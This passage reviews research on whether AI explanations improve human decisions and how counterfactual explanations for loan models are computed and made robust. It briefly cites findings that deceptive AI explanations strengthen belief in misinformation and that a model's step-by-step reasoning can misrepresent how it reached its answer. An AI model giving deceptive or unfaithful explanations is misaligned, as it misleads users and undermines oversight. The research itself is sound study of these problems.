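Some participants improved with the explanations and others got worse. One participant agreed with the model on 49 per cent of the images before seeing explanations and on 98 per cent afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Those who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve, but age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

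Such a predictor would have been hard to find with only ten participants. All of them also completed the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the changes. If the differences between people are real, a hospital could let clinicians try the explanations and then turn them off, though checking their results would be better than relying on their opinions alone.

### Confidence in loan and hiring decisions

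A confidence score is much simpler than an explanation and may influence people more. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed data from 242 people in two experiments, one on loan applications and one on job applications. Everyone saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and either a *local* explanation (a feature attribution) or a *model-centric* one (rules or a summary of how the model behaves).

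When the AI was right, its confidence was the strongest predictor of whether people were right too. High confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.8, and a local explanation multiplied them by 1.5. The regression coefficients imply the following rates of correct decisions:

| When the AI was right | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 49% | 59% |
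| High confidence | 73% | 81% |

(The text of the article puts the gain from local explanations lower, at about 6 per cent.)

These results show that people follow confident advice, but not that doing so is wise. The researchers had balanced the cases to make confident advice wrong about as often as hesitant advice, so participants gained nothing overall by trusting the AI more when it was confident. In real use, a well-calibrated confidence score would be more informative, because the model would be right more often when its confidence was high. The reanalysis also left out anyone who saw no explanation, so it cannot show whether either of the two kinds of explanation it compares is better than none.

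Cau and Spano also examined 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Local explanations seemed to reduce over-reliance among people who do not much enjoy demanding thought and increase it among people who do. This would be an example of opposite effects cancelling out, but the evidence is weak. The interaction was only just significant (p = 0.041), and the reported figures are inconsistent. The text gives over-reliance rates between 11 and 28 per cent, while the regression table implies rates between about 62 and 81 per cent for the hiring task.

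### Cognitive fit

Haag suggests that the type of explanation matters less than whether it suits the task. He bases this on cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 to explain conflicting results from experiments on graphs and tables. A graph suits someone looking for a trend, while a table suits someone who needs an exact figure. If the form does not suit the task, people have to translate the information in their heads, which takes effort and leads to mistakes.

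In the loan example, an attribution suits an officer who wants to know whether the model relied on the missed payments, because it shows their contribution directly. An officer who wants to know how much the bank could lend is better off with a counterfactual, which states an amount. With the other type of explanation, each officer would have to infer the answer.

The theory could explain why Haag found no difference between types of explanation. Suppose attributions raise accuracy by four points in one task and lower it by two in another, while counterfactuals lower it by two in the first and raise it by four in the second. Each type then raises accuracy by one point on average, and a meta-analysis that sorts experiments only by type will find them equal. Haag also cites some direct evidence from an experiment on classifying medical images, in which people did better and reported less mental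 effort with explanations of why the model gave its answer than with explanations of how the model works or what would change its output.

But in some of the experiments above, researchers tried to achieve a good fit and still found no clear gain. Bansal and colleagues used written arguments for the law school questions because highlighted words cannot show that two statements contradict each other. Nicolson and colleagues chose explanations that resemble the way clinicians reason. A defender of the theory can reply that the fit was not good enough, but if researchers judge the fit only after seeing the results, no result can count against the theory.

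A fair test would therefore establish in advance which type of explanation suits which task. Researchers could choose two tasks and two types of explanation, and ask independent judges to match them. They would then randomly assign participants to receive advice with one type of explanation or advice alone. Everyone would get the same recommendations, some of them wrong. If the theory is right, each type will improve decisions more than the other in the task it suits. If one type does better in both tasks, or neither does better than advice alone in the task it suits, the theory has failed this test.

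Such an experiment should also check whether people use the explanation's content or are merely reassured by having one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a suitable control. Without telling the doctors, the researchers shuffled the patient's characteristics and their contributions to the recommended insulin dose in ten cases, so that the explanation made no medical sense. If shuffled explanations improved decisions as much as real ones, the improvement could not be due to a better fit between explanation and task.

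## Why explanations raise trust even when the AI is wrong

Adding an explanation to an AI's advice barely improves people's decisions on average, but it may still make them trust the AI more. Atf and Lewis combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. They call this "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another. "Weak" is more accurate, because explainability accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

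The studies' results also differ far more than chance would explain (*I*² was 78 per cent). In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people worked with software that searches for good settings by trial and error. Their total trust scores rose with all three kinds of explanation tested, though practice may account for some of the rise, since their familiarity scores went up too. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised people's trust ratings, and they lowered them for the most accurate system. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested software agents that choose actions based on stored beliefs and goals. People trusted an agent less when it explained itself in full than when it gave no explanation, perhaps because the full explanations were too long or complex.

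Even a strong correlation between explanations and trust would not show that explanations improve decisions, because it doesn't account for whether the AI was right. More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the AI too little before, so a good explanation should sometimes lower trust. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who say that models people can read directly may also create distrust, and that the purpose of these models is to let users judge whether to trust them.

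### Three ways of counting reliance

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed measured behaviour and also collected ratings, such as trust or confidence. They conclude that the ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. Someone may report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them.

Some behavioural measures have a similar weakness, because they don't account for whether the AI's advice was right. Eight of the experiments reported how often people's final answers matched the AI's, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing the advice.

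Researchers who do take this into account still classify the same decision differently. Suppose a loan officer has already decided to refuse an applicant who would have repaid, and the AI then recommends refusal too. The traditional view, as Raees and Papangelis call it, counts this as over-reliance. The "appropriateness" view, their name for Schemmer and colleagues' approach, excludes the case because she and the AI agreed from the start. The "dominance" view, which is based on whether the AI's influence helps or harms the decision, counts it as "detrimental reliance". Ten experiments used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view, so readers cannot directly compare their rates of over-reliance.

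### More agreement, slightly worse decisions

A made-up example shows how agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions. A model's advice on loans is right 73 per cent of the time. Without explanations, officers accept 90 per cent of the right advice and reject 40 per cent of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 95 per cent of the right advice but reject only 25 per cent of the wrong advice. The formula for joint accuracy, *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*, gives:

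- without explanations: 0.73 × 0.90 + 0.27 × 0.40 = 0.765
- with explanations: 0.73 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 0.25 = 0.761

For 10,000 applications, the figures are:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 6,570 | 6,935 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 1,080 | 675 |
| **Correct decisions** | **7,650 (76.5%)** | **7,610 (76.1%)** |
| Wrong advice accepted | 1,620 | 2,025 |
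| **Decisions that agree with the AI** | **8,190 (82%)** | **8,960 (90%)** |

The officers gain 365 correct decisions by accepting right advice more often and lose 405 by rejecting wrong advice less often. A bank that looked only at agreement might conclude that the explanations were working. It would miss the 25% rise in the number of wrong recommendations its officers follow, which could be costly if the model's errors are serious.

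Right advice is 2.7 times as common as wrong advice here, so the 5-point rise in accepting right advice could have offset a fall of up to 13.5 points in rejecting wrong advice, but not a fall of 15 points.

### An explanation as a sign of competence

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people accept wrong advice that comes with an explanation. The reasons lead to different predictions about when explanations should help:

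| Proposed cause | Explanations should help when |
|---|---|
| People take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent | they also make the AI's limits clear |
| People have too much information to take in | they are short and draw attention to what is unusual |
| Checking the advice takes more effort than it seems worth | the task is hard, the explanation is easy to check and a lot is at stake |
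| The explanation gives people no way to check the answer | people can confirm an answer more easily than they can find one |

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied the first cause in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than 15,000 dollars. Participants could change their answers after seeing an AI's advice, and about half of them also saw a SHAP explanation. The AI was originally right 98 per cent of the time, but the researchers tampered with its inputs so that half of its advice was wrong. On average, participants abandoned one right answer to follow wrong advice and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers.

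Participants who found the AI more transparent rated it as more competent and held it more responsible for the result. Both beliefs were associated with giving up right answers for wrong advice, but neither was significantly associated with correcting wrong answers. Among people with the same beliefs about competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent were misled less often. Understanding the AI's reasons may therefore protect people from its errors, while seeing it as competent may make them more vulnerable.

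The evidence linking the explanations to these beliefs is weak. Seeing an explanation correlated at only about 0.10 with both trust in the AI's competence and being misled. In a sample of 200, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Participants also answered the questionnaire after the task, so some may have rated the AI as competent because they had followed it.

Meaningless explanations test more directly whether the mere presence of an explanation raises trust, because they can only reassure people. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* included random explanations, and these did not raise trust ratings either. When the system was right about 76 per cent of the time, people's behaviour showed the most trust with explanations that reflected how it worked and the most mistrust with random ones.

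If explanations mislead people by making an AI look too competent, telling them about its limits should help. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK, who rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each image came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that most influenced the AI. Before the task, one group saw no example predictions, while others saw examples in which the AI was confident, unconfident or both. The last group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's output.

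The warning had no reliable effect on scores on a general trust questionnaire. It did affect how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's actual performance, but only on some performance measures and mainly compared with the group that saw no examples. Among people who saw both kinds of example, those who got the warning did not differ reliably from those who didn't, so the warning itself may have added little.

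People's ratings also did not match the AI's performance any better as they worked through the 15 cases, but they never found out the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. They barely distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and expecting it to be accurate, and the three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. The experiment did not measure reliance, so it does not show whether such a warning would stop people from following wrong advice.

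### Too much information

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some participants were told that the model used two of these facts, and others that it used all eight. Some could also see how much weight the model gave each fact, and the rest saw the model as a black box. Only the presentation differed, so any difference in behaviour had to result from the presentation.

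Ten of the twelve test apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the model's weights were less likely to correct these two prices than people who could not.

General trust in the model does not explain this well. On the ordinary apartments, people who saw a simple model with its weights followed it no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs. If seeing the weights had made people trust the model more, they should have followed it more closely there too.

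The researchers suspected that people were too busy with the weights to notice the odd layouts. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a note that pointed out the unusual apartments, and the difference almost disappeared. There was already some evidence for this in the third experiment, where people made their own estimate before seeing the model. Those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had in the first two experiments.

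Shorter explanations should therefore help, and so should pointing out anything unusual about the case. A later analysis of the first two experiments supports keeping explanations short, since people did worst when they saw all eight weights. The result with the note is less useful to designers, because the note gave people the fact they needed. Software can produce such a note only if it can recognise what is unusual about a case, and it will miss some oddities that matter.

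### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. They might not bother when the benefit is small. For example, if a worker earns 10 cents for each right answer, the AI is wrong in 27 per cent of cases, and careful checking would correct half of its errors, then checking earns the worker an average of 10 × 0.27 × 0.5 = 1.35 cents per case. Few people would consider that worth a minute's work. If the AI is wrong in only 5 per cent of cases, checking earns a quarter of a cent.

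Explanations can encourage people to check an AI's answers by making checking easier, but in many earlier experiments they did not make it easier. Reading an AI's argument about a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage, and checking an AI's calorie estimate for every ingredient of a meal is about as hard as guessing the total.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice just as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice. People also followed wrong advice less often when the explanation was easier to understand and when a right answer paid more.

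These results suggest that over-reliance is partly a choice, and that the same person may check some advice carefully and accept other advice without thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, for example, that people rarely use an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of overreliance on automated recommendations. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often don't make decisions more accurate. They also cite an earlier review in which people were more likely to trust automation too much when it was harder to check. Both findings fit the idea that the effort of checking matters, though neither is as direct a test as the mazes.

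### Answers that people cannot check

*In Search of Verifiability*, a theoretical paper by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that explanations are useful only if they let people verify the AI's answer, and that in most tasks no kind of explanation makes this easy. Solving a maze is an exception, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit. But a loan officer who reads that missed payments lowered an applicant's score by 20 points still does not know whether the applicant will repay.

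This account and the effort-based one make different predictions for such tasks. If effort were the only problem, the bank could reduce over-reliance by simplifying the explanation or paying officers for accuracy. But neither measure will help much if the explanation contains nothing that would reveal a wrong answer.

The argument may be a little too strict. The officer who knows about the applicant's hospital stay can discount one of the model's reasons, even though she cannot verify that he will repay.

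Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the person's strategy. Suppose an officer cannot check the model's advice but knows that the model is right more often than she is. Her best strategy is to follow the advice, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Researchers who judge each case by its outcome will count the times she follows wrong advice as over-reliance.

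### Persuasive stories and conversations

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such arguments help people decide. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an older model, which was right about 67 to 76 per cent of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and three others also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

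The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. Only the neutral explanations led people to follow the AI significantly more often than when they saw its prediction alone, although the researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness. The extremely persuasive explanations may have put people off.

The researchers then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People in all groups followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but explanations seemed to narrow the gap. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. This exploratory result needs confirmation. The unchanged accuracy does not show whether the pattern is real, because even an equal rise of 5 points for right and wrong predictions would have improved accuracy by only about 2 points, which could easily go undetected in an experiment of this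 size.

Marusich and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people found stories based on SHAP explanations more convincing than the explanations alone in 93 per cent of cases. The stories improved people's understanding of the model but did not change how often they agreed with it.

All the explanations that Marusich and colleagues tested supported the model's actual prediction, but a system can also use explanations to mislead. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that systems that do this can strengthen people's belief in misinformation.

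A conversation might seem a better way to explain advice, because people can ask about whatever puzzles them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group got no explanations, and another could choose among five kinds on a dashboard. Two groups got the same kinds through versions of a scripted chat, with similar results, so the table shows only the basic version. The last group could type questions to an assistant based on GPT-4:

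| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Overall accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |

People in every group with explanations agreed with the AI more often and kept their own correct answers less often. Those using the language-model chat did worst on this measure, significantly worse than those using the dashboard. Differences in overall accuracy were not significant. Each participant saw only ten applications, with about three pieces of wrong advice, so the percentages in the third row are based on very few decisions per person.

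Most of this would not have shown up in trust questionnaires. Participants' ratings of the AI's competence and their general trust in it did not differ significantly between the groups. The dashboard and the scripted chats raised only ratings of how understandable and predictable the AI was.

The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. People who used the language-model chat were worse than the other groups given explanations at picking out the facts that mattered most to the loan model, which supports this idea.

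### Sources and real reasons

Naming a source can make a language model's answer easier to check. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had people rate answers that a system wrote from retrieved documents. Showing the source raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. People's trust did not always match the quality of the answers, and some ignored the explanations when they felt they already knew the topic. A source helps people catch wrong answers only if they open it and compare it with what the model wrote.

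A language model's explanation may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the output. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. Atf and Lewis cite 2023 research by Turpin that found this reasoning can misrepresent what led to the answer, even though it looks like a record of the process. Feature attribution methods such as SHAP have a related problem because they only approximate a complex model.

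Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but its explanation mentions only his income. A loan officer could check every figure in the explanation and never learn that the postcode mattered. If she used the explanation to predict how the model would treat other applicants, or to judge whether it discriminates, she would reach the wrong conclusion.

For a single decision, however, an unfaithful explanation can be useful. If a model cites the bank's rule that loans may not exceed a certain share of income, the officer can look up the rule and do the calculation herself. If the loan breaks the rule, she has a good reason to refuse it, even if the rule played no part in the model's answer. A faithful explanation may be less helpful here, because she cannot tell from the model's reliance on the postcode whether this applicant will repay.

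## How counterfactual explanations are computed

A bank can check a counterfactual explanation by changing the application as described and running the model again. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) point out in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* that a counterfactual, unlike an approximate feature attribution, is always true of the model because it reports an actual output. But many different changes could reverse the same refusal, so the software needs a rule for choosing among them.

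### The nearest approved application

Many later methods build on the rule that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*: choose the input that differs least from the real one and still gets the other output. Their way of finding it turns the training of a model around. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until the outputs fit. The search for a counterfactual keeps those weights fixed and adjusts the input. It looks for the input *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

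λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

*x* is the real application, *f*(*x′*) is the model's score for the changed one, and *y′* is the score the applicant needs. The squared term penalizes missing that score, and *d* is the distance between the two applications. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. If λ is small, the solution is an application that is almost unchanged and still refused. Wachter and colleagues therefore raise λ in steps, solving the problem again each time, until the score is close enough to the target.

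A made-up model with two inputs shows how this works. One input is income in thousands of dollars, and the other is credit utilisation, the percentage of the available credit that a person is using:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.04 × utilisation

The bank approves applications that score at least 0.5. An applicant with an income of 40 thousand dollars and a utilisation of 60 scores 0.05 × 40 − 0.04 × 60 = −0.4, which is 0.9 too low. He could reach the threshold with 18 thousand dollars more income (0.9 / 0.05) or 22.5 points less utilisation (0.9 / 0.04).

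To compare dollars with percentage points, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the typical spread of that input in the data and add up the results to get a distance. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value. If the spread is 15 thousand dollars for income and 20 points for utilisation, the distance is 18 / 15 = 1.2 for the extra income and 22.5 / 20 = 1.125 for the lower utilisation. The nearest approved application is therefore the one with lower utilisation, and the applicant learns that the bank would have approved the loan at a utilisation of 37.5 per cent.

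The search approaches this answer as λ grows:

| λ | Fall in utilisation | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 points | −0.125 |
| 10 | 20.9 points | 0.438 |
| 100 | 22.3 points | 0.494 |

The score never quite reaches 0.5, because the last small step always increases the distance more than it reduces the penalty. A programmer therefore has to aim slightly above the threshold or check the final answer.

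### How the distance decides the advice

The costs of 1.2 and 1.125 are so close that a different measure of distance easily changes the advice:

| How the distance counts changes | Nearest approved application |
|---|---|
| Adds up thousands of dollars and percentage points as they are | income up by 18 thousand |
| Divides each change by its typical spread, then adds them up | utilisation down by 22.5 points |
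| Divides each change by its typical spread, squares it, then adds them up | income up by 8.4 thousand and utilisation down by 12 points |

The recommendation also depends on which customers the bank uses to measure the spread of incomes. If their incomes had a spread of 17 thousand dollars instead of 15 thousand, the extra income would count as a distance of 1.06 and become the recommendation, even with the same model and applicant.

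Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and admission test score. They asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 3.7 and a test score of 48, plain squared distance gave a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. Grade averages vary over a much narrower range than test scores, so even a change that was large for a grade average added little to the distance. With the spread-adjusted sum, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the test score fell to 32.4.

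### From the nearest point to usable advice

The squared distance in the last row of the table produces advice to change both inputs. With twenty inputs, it would tend to produce advice to change all twenty a little, which is hard to read and even harder to follow. A plain sum of changes favours solutions that leave most inputs alone, a property called *sparsity*. DiCE, the software by Mothilal and colleagues, also increases sparsity after the search by resetting small changes in numerical inputs to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the model still gives the favourable output.

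The search can also suggest larger changes than the applicant needs. If the model's output is a probability of approval and the target is 1, the squared term still penalises an application that has already reached 0.8. DiCE replaces this term with a *hinge loss*, a penalty that falls to zero once the output is past the threshold by a set margin, which in its formula happens at a probability of about 0.73.

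Some changes are impossible, however small. The law school data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and the search at first returned values such as 0.3. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with each permitted value and kept the closer result. For every black student they list, the counterfactual now included being white. No student can act on that, but it showed that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged cannot show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the output.

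DiCE lets users lock inputs such as race, or limit an input's range, for example by ruling out incomes above 200,000 dollars. A bank that locks race when generating advice for applicants should still run the search without the lock when it audits the model, because the lock would hide evidence of discrimination.

A single list of changeable inputs does not suit everyone, since one applicant can work more hours while another is caring for a parent. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking people beforehand which inputs they cannot change and how hard it would be to change the others. The search then excludes the inputs they cannot change and penalizes changes to the others according to how hard they would be. In the paper's experiments, excluding inputs could make the recommendations much less realistic and leave more people without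 any that worked. Penalizing changes did less damage but sometimes still led to recommendations to change the input a person least wanted to change.

Changing an input can also be allowed and easy, yet produce an application unlike any real one. *Simple Steps to Success* (Hamer, Perello and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender whose model uses an applicant's bank balance and credit score. The smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary is to *lower* the credit score and raise the balance slightly. This moves the applicant away from the people the model approves and into a region with few data points, where the model's output means little.

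The usual way to avoid unrealistic counterfactuals is to add a *plausibility* constraint, which requires the changed application to resemble real ones. Hamer and colleagues instead sort past applicants into groups and, for each group, suggest changes that would move the applicant towards its approved members, usually giving the most weight to those most similar to the applicant. The applicant makes some changes, then returns for new suggestions based on the updated application.

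Plausible advice may still call for a change the applicant can't make directly. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a similar person with a higher credit score. Such people exist, but applicants can't set their own scores, which change only when something else does, such as salary or savings.

### Several answers, and ranges

A single recommendation is of little use to someone who cannot follow it, so DiCE searches for several at once. Running an ordinary search repeatedly from random starting points often produces near-copies. DiCE avoids them by adding a reward for *diversity* to the sum it minimises:

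average penalty for missing the target + λ₁ × average distance from the real application − λ₂ × diversity

DiCE measures diversity by building a table of how similar each pair of counterfactuals is, with similarity equal to 1 / (1 + their distance), and taking the table's determinant. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity, so identical counterfactuals score 0. In the loan example, advice to lower utilisation by 22.5 points and advice to lower it by 24.5 points are 0.1 apart and score 0.17, whereas advice about utilisation and advice about income are 2.325 apart and score 0.91.

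Mothilal and colleagues tested this on four datasets, two of which concerned credit. Even when they requested ten counterfactuals at once, nearly all were valid and different from one another. On loans from the company LendingClub, the numerical inputs varied up to eleven times as much as with other methods. The counterfactuals were also further from the original applications, because a search for varied counterfactuals cannot keep them all close to the original.

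Exact targets create another difficulty. If the applicant aims for a utilisation of 37.5 per cent and reaches 38.5, his score is 0.46 and the bank refuses him again. A range gives him more room. The bank could tell him that it would approve any income of at least 46 thousand combined with a utilisation of at most 45 per cent. In this model it is enough to check the worst combination, 46 and 45, which scores exactly 0.5. In a neural network, refusals may lie between two approved points, so the software has to make sure that the whole region is safe. (The next section describes a test of whether ranges help people more than single points.)

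*Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) examines what happens when people make only part of the recommended change. Someone told that they need 1,000 dollars more a month may reapply with 800 more. That may be enough if the counterfactual lay well inside the approved region. Otherwise, the software runs a new search from the applicant's new position and may recommend something quite different. A person who has paid off two of four credit cards could receive new advice that makes no use of that progress.

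Zhou proved that this cannot happen if the search always finds the approved input that takes the least effort to reach and breaks ties consistently, provided people move the same fraction of the way towards it on every numerical input. The target then stays the same, and the total effort never exceeds the original estimate. In the loan example, after utilisation falls by 10 points, the remaining 12.5 points require an effort of 0.63, compared with 0.67 for an extra 10 thousand dollars in income, so the advice is unchanged. Much of the software in use relies on random or local searches, which lack this guarantee.

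### When one change causes another

All these methods treat each input as if it could change without affecting the others. Karimi and colleagues object that when an applicant changes one input, others change too. They study *algorithmic recourse*, a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable automated decision about them by changing something about their situation. They propose searching for the easiest action whose combined effects lead to approval.

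Suppose that each extra thousand dollars of income also lowers utilisation by 0.5 points, because people with more money pay down their cards. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to this applicant. With an income of 40 and a utilisation of 60, he fits the rule "utilisation = 80 − 0.5 × income". The 80 stands for everything else that affects his borrowing, and it stays fixed.
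2. Set the new income, say 52.9 thousand.
3. Calculate what follows. Utilisation falls to about 53.6 per cent, and the score rises to 0.5.

Each extra thousand dollars of income now adds 0.05 directly and 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 through utilisation, or 0.07 in total. The applicant therefore needs only 0.9 / 0.07 = 12.9 thousand dollars more, at a cost of 12.9 / 15 = 0.86. Lowering utilisation by 22.5 points still has a cost of 1.125, because it doesn't change his income. The best advice is now to raise income rather than lower utilisation.

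In Karimi and colleagues' example, an applicant earns 75,000 dollars, has 25,000 in the bank, and needs either 25,000 more in salary or 5,000 more in savings. If people save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise of 10,000 also adds 3,000 to savings, and the two together are enough. The raise takes about half as much effort as saving the 5,000 directly, when effort is measured relative to the range of each input.

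Counterfactuals that ignore causal links between features can also lead to advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual recommends a higher altitude. The higher site is colder, so the predicted yield may not improve.

They then compared the two approaches using the German credit records of 50 people whom a model had rated as bad risks. Following advice that ignored causes would have taken on average 39 per cent more effort with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another. The older approach would have required one 32-year-old man to wait six years. The causal approach recommended that he wait one year and borrow 800 dollars less, which would also shorten the repayment period.

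The direction of this result was guaranteed, because Karimi and colleagues prove that their method cannot do worse if the causal model is right, and they assumed in the experiment that it was. They supplied the causal diagram themselves and estimated the effects in it by fitting straight lines to the data.

An error in the causal model may lead to advice that fails. If an extra thousand dollars actually lowers utilisation by only 0.2 points, the applicant who earns 12.9 thousand more scores about 0.35, and the bank refuses him. Raising his income by the 15.5 thousand he needed would still have had the lower cost, 1.03, so the advice picked the right change but understated its size. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach to this problem.

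Hamer and colleagues think the necessary causal knowledge is often unavailable, which is one reason they work with directions. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026) note in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* that researchers use plausibility as a substitute. The substitute is partial, because records of real applicants with high incomes and low utilisation show that the combination is plausible, but not whether a raise would lower this applicant's utilisation.

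Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and that people can use counterfactuals without them, for example to spot a mistake in their records. This is a good defence of counterfactuals as explanations, since someone who only wants to know how the model treats other inputs doesn't need a causal model. But counterfactuals are also used as advice, and someone who plans to spend a year following that advice does need a causal model.

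### Why there are so many valid answers

The two recommendations in the loan example are the ends of a line of possible changes. Every combination on the line adds 0.9 to the score, which is just enough for approval. For example, the applicant could earn 9 thousand dollars more and reduce utilisation by 11.25 points. Changes beyond the line also suffice. With more inputs, there are more such combinations. A neural network's boundary may also curve, so that searches from different starting points find different counterfactuals, each closer to the original case than any other counterfactual near it. Wachter and colleagues suggest showing people several of these.

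All of these answers are true of the model, so whoever chooses the distance measure, the locked inputs and the number of answers determines which ones people see. A lender can use those choices to steer applicants towards earning more or borrowing less without making a false statement. The standard choice, the nearest counterfactual, assumes that people prefer smaller changes, but Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) found in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* that people's acceptance of advice did not depend on its distance.

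The bank's model is also one of many it could have had. Training usually starts from random weights, and a different start can produce a model that is about as accurate but has a different decision boundary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls this predictive multiplicity and cites it as an early reason for doubting ordinary counterfactuals.

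### When the bank retrains its model

A bank may update its model while an applicant is still following the advice. Suppose the applicant lowers his utilisation to exactly 37.5 per cent, but the bank has meanwhile retrained its model, and the weight on utilisation has risen from 0.04 to 0.042. His score is now 2.0 − 1.575 = 0.425, and he is refused even though he made the full change given in the explanation. He would have passed at 35.7 per cent. The nearest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to such changes because it lies on the decision boundary.

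Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often this happens. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and generated counterfactuals for them. They then tested the same counterfactuals on 200 changed versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. These included a new random start, training on a resampled dataset, a different network size and small random shifts in the weights. The results for one set of credit data, averaged over all eight kinds, were:

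| Method | Changed models that still approve | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest approved case in the data | 83% | 0.86 |
| APΔS (tests random small shifts in the weights) | 95% | 0.36 |
| RobX, ordinary setting | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 1.37 |

RobX runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a candidate counterfactual. If the outputs are too low or vary too much, RobX moves the candidate towards a real approved case that passes the same test. The resulting counterfactuals are very stable, but they require more than twice as much change as those from Wachter and colleagues' search. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes this trade-off adjustable with a single setting for how strongly a group of different models must favour approval.

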